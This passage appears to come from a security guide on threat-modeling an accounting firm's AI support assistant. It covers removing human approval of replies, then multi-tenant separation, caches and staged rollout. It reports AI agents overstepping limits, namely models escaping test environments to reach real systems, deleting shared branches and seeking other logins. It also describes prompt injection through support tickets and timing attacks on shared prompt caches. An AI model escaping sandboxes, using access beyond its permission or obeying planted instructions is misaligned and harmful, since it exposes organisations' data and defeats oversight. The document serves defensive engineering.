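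OpenAI could do this because only a limited group was using the model and someone was watching. Its account includes no failure rates, and it judged every action that the new safeguards missed to be low-severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model could stop, had the command not timed out. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the weeks after access returned. The next day, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

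That disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, in which Claude models try to break into invented companies. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. In six of 141,006 runs, models got into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day. The false assumption had stood for about three months, and a day of checking would have exposed it.

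Anthropic now thinks it has to model such threats differently as models become more capable. A sufficiently capable agent was itself a threat in a test environment that had seemed low-risk because it contained only invented companies and nothing real to steal. The accounting firm's record has a similar entry about where its assistant's server can connect. An engineer can write a nightly test that tries to reach an unapproved address and raises an alarm if it connects.

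### The session

The four people who met about the email tool meet again for two hours, while sending replies that no one has read is still a proposal. They first mark which of the six parts of autonomy the proposal would change. The product manager asked for fewer approvals, and the team adds automatic starts to the list.

Next, they look for every threat where an employee is the last remaining control. These are in the last column of the table from the email session, which lists what the software limits don't cover, such as false advice in plain words. With more autonomy, those threats would have no control left. The team also has to drop the limit "never send a message that an employee hasn't approved", and it doesn't move on until it has a replacement that software can enforce.

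The team then decides what counts as routine. If the model sorts the emails, a customer can write a hostile one that the model labels routine. The team assumes that some hostile emails will get through, so it limits what a routine run can read. The run can't open account records, invoices, staff notes or the internal handbook, only a store of pages that the firm would be willing to publish. Using the path count from the email session, the team finds that unread replies now have 3 × 0 × 1 = 0 paths for stealing data. The new limit is "never send an unread message from a run that can open private data". About 500 emails a day qualify, while the product manager had hoped for 1,200.

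The team also lists failures that need no attacker. In Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents, one agent deleted shared copies of code after a user asked it to "clean up old branches", and another searched for other logins when its own didn't work. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. A support assistant might similarly promise a refund that the firm doesn't owe. Software can't easily recognise a promise, so the support lead suggests a first stage in which the assistant only chooses among 60 answers that she has approved, and the mail software sends the chosen one unchanged. At worst, a customer would then receive a correct answer that doesn't address their question.

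Automatic starts bring back denial of service, which had hardly mattered while employees started every run. A stranger could send thousands of emails and run up the firm's bill with the model supplier. The assistant could also answer a customer's out-of-office message, which would trigger another one, and so on all night. The team sets limits in the software that starts the runs:

- one automatic reply per case per day;
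- 60 automatic replies an hour;
- two minutes for each run;
- a daily spending cap.

AWS also wants fixed controls of this kind outside the agent, and advises firms to match their strictness to the agent's scope.

These limits matter most in the time before anyone notices a problem. According to Help Net Security, specialists at Amazon and the SANS Institute propose a measure for this called "attack surface minutes", which is how long a weakness stays exploitable before a control contains it. If the support desk checked the log only in the evening, a fault at nine in the morning could affect all 500 of the day's replies. The specialists recommend automatic cut-offs that suspend an agent without waiting for a person to confirm. Anthropic's check, for example, stops a Claude Code session after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. The accounting firm suspends unread replies if the mail software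 refuses three calls in a row, or if employees cancel three queued messages within an hour.

Suspension doesn't have to stop the whole assistant. AWS recommends that a system drop to a lower level of autonomy when something looks wrong, so routine replies go back to the approval queue. This works only if the support lead keeps enough trained staff to approve them, even after the firm is used to working without approvals. At 30 seconds each, 500 replies a day take more than four hours to approve.

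### Evidence before the approval step goes

The session ends with a list of what the firm has to see before it removes approval. The lead engineer confirms each item.

| Evidence | How the firm gets it | Reason to keep approval |
|---|---|---|
| A logged trial | Software marks each draft that would have gone out unread, while staff still read them all | A harmful draft among the last 3,000 |
| The reviewers' catch rate | The team mixes 40 bad drafts into the queue, and the mail software can't send them | Staff catch nearly all of them, so removal would cost a lot |
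| A way to undo | Each reply waits 30 minutes before it goes, and staff can cancel it | Nobody has time to watch the queue |
| Working limits | An engineer tries to exceed each limit on volume, time and spending | A limit that exists only in the prompt |
| A stop procedure | The support lead sends all replies back to the approval queue on an ordinary working day | The switch takes more than ten minutes, or the desk can't cope |

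The length of the trial depends on how rare a harm the firm wants to rule out. If staff find no harmful drafts among n independent ones, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Supporting a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 drafts with no harmful ones, or six working days at 500 drafts a day. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 drafts, or 60 working days. The firm chooses the short trial for the stage with approved answers and the long one for replies that the assistant writes itself.

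A trial records only the harm that staff notice. If they spend five seconds on each draft, 3,000 drafts with no reported problems may mean that nobody looked properly. So a second person reads a random sample slowly, and the team plants its 40 bad drafts during the trial. If staff catch 22 of them, the measured catch rate is 55%, and the true rate could be from about 40% to 70%. That is precise enough to distinguish a desk that catches half of bad drafts from one that catches 90%.

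Ordinary mail also contains few attacks, so even a perfect trial provides little evidence of how the system handles them. The team therefore reuses the hostile emails from its test of the email tool and adds some written to look routine.

The 30-minute delay gives employees time to cancel a reply before it is sent. At about 50 replies an hour, some 25 are waiting at any time. An employee who spots one strange reply can cancel the rest, so a forum post that spoils every answer does less damage. The delay does customers little harm, because a routine question rarely needs an answer within half an hour.

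The firm releases the change in stages, as AWS advises. It first lets the assistant send approved answers for one product without staff reading them. Replies that the assistant writes itself follow only after the longer trial. The permission to send unread replies expires after six months unless someone renews it with new figures for the catch rate and the cancellations. If it expires, every reply goes through the approval queue again.

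## Before one build serves several customers

Some months after the assistant starts sending replies that no one has read first, the accounting firm's sales team finds 40 other firms that want it for their own support desks. The firm plans to serve them all from one build. The recorded assumption that only the firm's own support staff use the assistant would then be false, even though the sales team sees the plan as selling the same product to more customers.

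Each of the 40 firms becomes a tenant, and any tenant can be an attacker. Its employees have logins, can experiment all day, and may work for another tenant's competitor. Anyone willing to pay the monthly fee can join. *CachePrune* (2026), a study of caches shared by several users, assumes this kind of attacker, someone who has an ordinary user's rights and works only through the normal interface.

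Adding customers also changes which documents can be trusted. The accounting firm trusted its support handbook because only its own staff could edit it. A second firm's handbook is untrusted for everyone except that firm. If the assistant searches all the handbooks together, false information in one can end up in another firm's drafts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the "malicious content provider" as a separate class of attacker, who controls something the agent reads but may never use the agent. A customer can be both this kind of attacker and a user.

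The tenants' own customers add to the risk. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company Cato against Atlassian, which makes software for handling support tickets. An outsider files a ticket that contains planted instructions. When an employee has an AI tool process the ticket, the tool follows those instructions with the employee's access rights and can copy internal data into the outsider's ticket. This exposes only one organisation's data, because the employee has no access to any other's. If the accounting firm's assistant worked through one account that opened all 40 firms' records, an email to any one firm could expose the records of the other 39.

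### Three ways to divide the system

The session starts with how much the firms will share. There are three common arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the firms share | What happens if a programmer forgets a check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | The build, the people who run it and perhaps the model supplier's account | Usually nothing, because no connection to another firm's data exists | 40 systems to run and update |
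| Shared software, separate data | One running program, which opens a different database and search index for each firm | The program opens the wrong database, or none | 40 sets of stores and logins |
| Full sharing | Everything, with a label on each record that identifies its owner | A search without the label returns every firm's records | Little to run, but every search needs the label |

The third column matters most for security. Programmers will eventually forget a check, so it's safer if forgetting causes an error instead of a leak. With separate databases, a request that doesn't identify the firm fails because it has no database to open, whereas with full sharing the same request succeeds and returns other firms' data.

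Separate copies take more work to maintain than they seem to at first. If the accounting firm still makes 40 edits a month, 40 copies need 1,600 updates a month, and a copy that misses one is no longer the system that the team reviewed. The copies also aren't fully separate. A bad edit to the prompt reaches all of them, and if they share one account with the model supplier, they may also share a cache there.

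A firm can mix the arrangements. The accounting firm runs one program for everyone but gives each customer its own database, search index and mail login. It offers a separate copy, at a higher price, to any customer whose contracts forbid sharing.

### The components that firms share

Before looking at new components, the team reviews its old limits, because several were set for a single organisation. The lookup software, for example, takes the customer number only from the case system. With 40 firms, two may both have a customer 4417, so the lookup could follow its rule and still return the wrong firm's invoices. It now needs the firm as well as the number, and must take the firm from the employee's login.

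The mail software has a similar problem. It deletes links to every site except the firm's own, so an engineer will naturally extend the list of allowed sites to 41. A reply to one firm's customer could then include a link to a competitor's site. The software needs a separate list for each firm.

The team then goes through the shared components one by one. In the table, Firm A and Firm B stand for any two of the 40 firms.

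| Component | How Firm B's data or influence can reach Firm A | Separation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | Firm A's question resembles Firm B's notes, so the search returns them | One index for each firm | Put a unique phrase in B's documents and search for it as A |
| Prompt and computation caches | A faster answer shows A that someone else sent the same text, or A receives an answer saved for B | A separate cache key or supplier workspace for each firm | Send the same long prompt as B and then as A, and see whether A's request uses the cache |
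| Memory and staff notes | Text planted in B's case changes A's later drafts | Separate stores, which the software chooses from the login | Save an odd instruction as B and open a similar case as A |
| Logs | An export or a dashboard for A includes B's prompts | The owner's label on every entry | Export A's log and search it for B's phrase |
| Fine-tuned model parts | The model repeats drafts it learned from B, or copies B's false corrections | One trained part for each firm, or none | Put a unique phrase in B's training drafts and try to get it out as A |
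| Tool credentials | One login opens every firm's mailbox | One login for each firm | Call the tool as A with one of B's case numbers, which must fail |
| System prompt | Example drafts from B's real cases appear in the common instructions | No customer's text in the common part | Print the full prompt for one of A's cases and look for anything of B's |
| Usage quotas | B uses up the allowance that A also depends on | Limits and cut-offs for each firm | Flood the service as B and time A's replies |

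A search index finds documents by similarity, so it doesn't account for who owns them unless somebody adds that information. According to Help Net Security, the specialists from Amazon and the SANS Institute want software to filter the results before they reach the model's prompt. Once another firm's notes are in the prompt, the only remaining protection is an instruction to the model to ignore them.

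A cache can also store finished answers. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, distinguishes caches that need an exact match from "semantic" caches, which return a saved answer to any question similar enough to an earlier one. A secret key for each customer separates their entries in an exact-match cache. It doesn't do so in a semantic cache, because two questions stay similar whatever the key, so each customer needs a separate index. If the assistant reuses saved drafts for similar questions, a common one such as "Why was I charged twice?" could give Firm A's employee a draft that explains a charge to one of Firm B's customers, without any attack.

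Training is the hardest component to separate by customer afterwards. The accounting firm would like to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples) using the drafts that staff at all 40 firms have corrected. The numbers inside a trained model can't be labelled by owner as database records can, so no access check can hold back what the model learned from one firm. A firm that wanted to hurt its rivals could also "correct" good drafts into bad ones. The team decides against training on tenants' text for now.

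Dehghantanha and Homayoun count using up a system's quotas or running up its bills as an attack goal in itself. The accounting firm's limits on unread replies make this easy. It allowed 60 automatic replies an hour, or 1.5 for each of 40 firms, and a single busy firm could use them all. It also suspends unread replies when the mail software refuses three calls in a row, so an attacker who writes to one firm could stop the replies of the other 39. Both limits have to apply to each firm separately, with a higher overall limit to protect the accounting firm's bill.

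Problems may take longer to appear in memory than in other components. Baek and colleagues found that published attack experiments cover long-lasting or slowly developing threats less than others, so the team has few test cases to borrow.

### 1,560 pairs and eight components

Forty firms make 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs. The order matters because Firm A reading Firm B's data is a different failure from Firm B reading Firm A's. The accounting firm's own support desk is also a tenant, which brings the total to 41 × 40 = 1,640.

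After the session on the email tool, the assistant had 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 attack paths. If each of the 40 firms has the same nine and nothing separates the firms, an instruction in any firm's email can reach any other firm's stores, which adds 40 × 39 × 9 = 14,040 paths between firms.

No team can review 14,040 paths, but one rule in the lookup software closes all of them by letting a run open only the stores of the firm whose employee is logged in. The work then depends on the number of shared components, which is eight in the table, whether the accounting firm has four tenants or 400.

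This holds only if each component enforces the separation in one place. Suppose four features search the notes: drafting, finding similar cases, monthly reports and exports. If each has its own filter, the team has four filters to check, and whoever builds a fifth feature may forget to add one. The accounting firm therefore lets features reach the notes only through the lookup software. Somebody also has to review any pair of tenants with a special arrangement, such as two in the same group that want to see each other's cases.

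A program can still test every pair of tenants every night. The firm plants a unique phrase in each tenant's data, and the program searches for each phrase from every other tenant's login. At one second a search, the 1,560 searches take 26 minutes. This catches a mistake in one tenant's configuration, which a test on two invented tenants would miss.

### What a shared cache gives away

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it writes a word. Many suppliers store the results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. This is called prompt caching, and it makes answers faster and cheaper. But if strangers share the cache, a fast answer also shows that someone else recently sent the same text.

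Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 model suppliers for prompt caches shared between users in September and early October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same beginning. The researchers compared 250 response times collected this way with 250 for fresh random prompts. They detected caching at eight suppliers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated users. They reported the results to the suppliers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations.

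Gu and colleagues couldn't use this to reconstruct anyone's prompt, because one wrong guess ends the attempt and the attacker's own guesses enter the cache. They could, in principle, confirm a guess. Addagada argues that confirming a guess is enough in many businesses, because their prompts follow a template. In Addagada's example, an application always asks for the transactions of a given account in a given month. An attacker who knows the template needs only one request to check whether somebody has recently asked about a particular account number.

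A tenant of the accounting firm knows the template better than most attackers because it uses the same build. But unlike the researchers, it can't send prompts directly to the model. It can supply only emails and records, so it would have to get the firm's software to assemble a prompt with the right beginning. That is still a risk, but a smaller one than a search without an owner's label, which returns the invoice itself.

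Suppliers have mostly responded by separating caches by customer account. That doesn't separate the 40 firms, because they all share the accounting firm's account with the supplier. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) documents this problem at OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its users' requests to many model suppliers. Between 12 November and 8 December 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks with about 9,000 requests. Two accounts that used a supplier directly shared no cache. When they went through OpenRouter, which by default used its own account with each supplier, they shared a cache at all three. On Groq, every request that should have missed the cache came back with a report of cached text, while the rate on OpenAI was only 4.8%. Fireworks didn't report cached text, but Fahey could detect the sharing from response times. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own accounts through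 OpenRouter.

Fahey calls this a gap in responsibility. The suppliers kept customers apart correctly, and OpenRouter only forwarded requests, so neither had an obvious reason to look. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, but didn't reply after Fahey granted it. The study covered one model at each supplier and used random prompts, so it shows that users shared caches, but not that anyone read another user's data. The accounting firm would be in OpenRouter's position once its second tenant logs in.

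Keeping a shared cache and hiding its effect, for instance by delaying fast answers, doesn't work, as Sun and Xiao (2026) explain in *Where the Savings Go*. A server processes waiting requests in order, so when it skips work on one request, every request behind it finishes sooner. An attacker can send a few tiny requests just after the test prompt and time those instead. On one server running at up to half its capacity, a single attempt could detect cached texts of 256 tokens (word fragments) or more, with a rate of correct detections at least 98 percentage points above the rate of false alarms. Random delays hid the cache's effect only when they were roughly ten times as long as the time saved.

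Sun and Xiao also tested a shared document search. In 85% to 97% of cases, an attacker who knew when the victim asked a question could tell which of four passages the search had returned first. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. At a support desk, the passage can reveal what the customer is complaining about. The results were much weaker in some settings, and a single attempt revealed almost nothing when four servers took requests in turn. Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial service.

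They recommend a separate cache key for each group whose members trust one another. The key should come from whichever layer of software knows where the groups divide, which here is the accounting firm's own program. If the firm runs the model on its own servers with a program such as vLLM, it can add the key to each request. If it buys access, it depends on what the supplier offers. Since 5 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Anthropic has separated caches by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. The accounting firm could therefore create 40 workspaces. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI still separate caches only by organisation.

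Separate caches raise costs, especially when tenants are small. If a firm sends 50 emails at random times over an eight-hour day, about 41% come within five minutes of the previous one, which is how long Anthropic keeps a cache by default. Anthropic charges 10% of the normal price to read cached text and 125% to store it, so the fixed instructions at the start of each prompt would cost about 78% of the normal price. If all 40 firms shared one cache, the instructions would cost about 10%.

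Addagada proposes a compromise in which customers share the cache for the common instructions but are separated from the point where the private text begins. Addagada estimates that this keeps about 93% of the savings for a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, and 63% when only 1,500 are shared. Addagada didn't measure these savings, and tested the defence only in simulation. Sun and Xiao point out that outsiders can still detect which template is in use, but that reveals nothing when every firm has the same one.

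Caches can also appear without the firm deciding to add them. The cloud company DigitalOcean announced in its *Release Note*, which it last verified on 20 August 2026, that its service for routing requests to models now automatically applies prompt caching to eligible Anthropic requests unless the customer opts out. A team that had checked its caches in July would have needed to check again. The accounting firm adds its model supplier's release notes to the lead engineer's monthly reading.

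### Asana's tool server

Leaks between customers happened before AI agents had tools. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. The case closest to the accounting firm's plan was two years later at Asana, which sells project-management software to companies.

On 1 May 2025, Asana released a server that let outside AI systems work with its customers' projects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that on 4 June Asana found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users at another, and took the server offline. The bug seems to have been there since the release, 34 days earlier. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists tasks, project details, team information,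 comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. The exposure stayed within each user's access scope, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana said the bug did not result from a hack, and UpGuard found no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

No attacker or planted instruction was involved. Asana had kept customers' projects apart for years, but the bug was in new code that offered another way to reach them. A team therefore has to check separation again for each new route to the data, even if the database hasn't changed. It isn't certain that a test with two invented customers would have found this bug, because Asana made its analysis of the cause available only on request.

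Making the release opt-in didn't limit the damage much. Asana's *MCP Server* described the server as an experimental beta, offered "as is", but about 1,000 customers were still affected. A smaller first group would have exposed fewer organisations during the same 34 days.

Asana's customers also waited for an explanation. The status posts reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) describe the shutdown on 5 June as maintenance and first mention a bug on 16 June, the day Asana notified customers. The server came back the next day, and SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) notes that users had to reconnect by hand. Asana offered affected organisations logs so they could check what had happened. The accounting firm could do the same only if each log entry recorded whose data a request returned as well as who sent it, so the team adds the data's owner to the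 log.

### Settings that differ by customer

The 40 firms don't all want the same assistant. The product manager plans six settings that each firm can switch on or off: the email tool, unread replies, formatted messages, a folder for outside accountants' uploads, the tax-rate lookup, and a memory of what each customer has tried. These settings allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations from one build, and the team doesn't have time to hold a threat-modeling session for each.

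The review covers the most permissive combination of features that the software allows. With every feature off, the assistant has no outbound channel, so there are no paths for stealing data. With only the email tool on, it has the nine paths from the earlier session. With everything on, the upload folder and the memory each add a source and a store, and formatted messages and the tax-rate lookup each add a channel. That makes 5 sources × 5 stores × 3 channels = 75 paths. If the limits outside the model hold for all 75, they also hold for every firm that switches something off.

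"Most permissive" means every feature on and every safeguard off, so the team has to work out which position of each switch is riskier. The email tool is riskier on, but a setting called "require approval" would be riskier off. A reviewer who turned everything on would have tested the safer version.

In this case the limits fail because formatted messages can load images, which can leak data. The team could remove the formatting setting, but some firms want their logo in replies. Instead, the team makes the software block any setup that combines formatted messages with access to private data stores. That leaves two combinations to review, formatted messages with access to public pages only, and plain text with access to private data stores.

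Once the team has reviewed these two, a firm can change its settings within them without a session, like any other class of change approved in advance. Adding a seventh setting triggers a session because it raises the ceiling for every firm. Adding a free-text box where a firm's administrator can write instructions for the assistant also triggers one. The team can't list every text that 40 administrators might write, so it assumes the worst one and checks that it could affect only that administrator's own firm.

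Each firm needs its own approved answers and its own trial before it can switch on the setting for unread replies, because the accounting firm's trial and 60 approved answers don't cover another firm's staff or products. The support lead also can't watch how fast 40 other desks approve their drafts, so the software has to measure this and report it to each firm's manager.

### What to decide early and what can wait

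The accounting firm is better prepared than it might have been. At the design session, the product manager's wish list included selling the assistant, so the engineers labeled every record in the four private stores with its owner. They forgot to do the same for the prompt log, which they had only discovered that afternoon.

The log is easy to fix. The software starts labelling new entries, and the unlabelled ones disappear because the firm deletes entries after 30 days. Until the second customer arrives, everything in an unlabelled store belongs to one customer, so a single command can label it all. Once the store holds two firms' records, someone has to work out who owns each one, so the second customer is a more important deadline than the fortieth.

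Other components differ in how much it costs to separate them later:

- Quotas, cut-offs and cache keys are settings or short pieces of code, which an engineer can add in days.
- Tool logins take longer because each firm has to issue one, and some will be slow to do it.
- A search index can be rebuilt from the original documents, provided the originals have labels.
- A memory that has mixed several firms' cases usually has to be deleted.
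- A model trained on several firms' text has to be trained again without it.

Design review should settle the owner's label, the rule that software takes the owner from the login, and whether anyone may train on customers' text. These take little work while the system is still a proposal. The other decisions can wait for the session before the second customer, when the team will know which components exist and what the customers want to switch on. A firm that is sure it will never have a second customer can skip all of this, though its sales plans may change.

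### Tests before the second customer

The team creates two invented firms with the same customer numbers, similar invoices and nearly identical support questions. With customer 4417 in both firms, a lookup that ignores which firm owns the record returns a plausible wrong answer, and the test fails. Tests often miss this mistake because they use data that is easy to tell apart.

An engineer first runs the checks in the component table by calling each component directly, without the model. A request from Firm A's login for Firm B's case must fail every time. The team then sends Firm A hostile emails asking for Firm B's invoices, and checks both the model's prompt and the draft. The test fails if Firm B's invoice was in the prompt, even if the model refused to share it, because it may not refuse next time.

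The cache check can easily pass for the wrong reason. Anthropic's service reports how many tokens of each request came from the cache, so the engineer doesn't have to time responses. But it doesn't cache prompts shorter than 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, and gives no error when it skips them. A short test prompt would therefore show no sharing whatever the settings. The test would also miss sharing if the cache expired before the second request arrived. So the engineer first sends the same prompt twice as Firm A and confirms that the second request uses the cache, and only then repeats it as Firm B. Gu et al. and Fahey both began with a single account for the same reason.

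Some leaks happen only when two customers use the system at the same time, because the software mixes up their requests. Tests run one after another can't find these. The team has a program send 30,000 requests from both firms at once and searches every answer for the other firm's unique phrase. If none contains it, the rule from the trial of unread replies suggests a leak rate below about one in 10,000 for traffic like the test's. The test runs overnight and takes no staff time, so the team repeats it for every new build.

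The team also practises removing a customer. It deletes Firm B, then searches the stores, saved drafts, logs and backups for Firm B's phrase. Any place the phrase still appears is a component that the diagram lacks or that the team forgot to separate.

The firm then admits its customers gradually. Two real firms that don't compete with each other use the assistant for the first month, with the email tool on and unread replies off. Eight more join in the second month, and the other 30 follow if the nightly searches have found nothing. The sales team would rather start all 40 at once, but the product manager agrees to the schedule after he works out how many customers a failure could affect.
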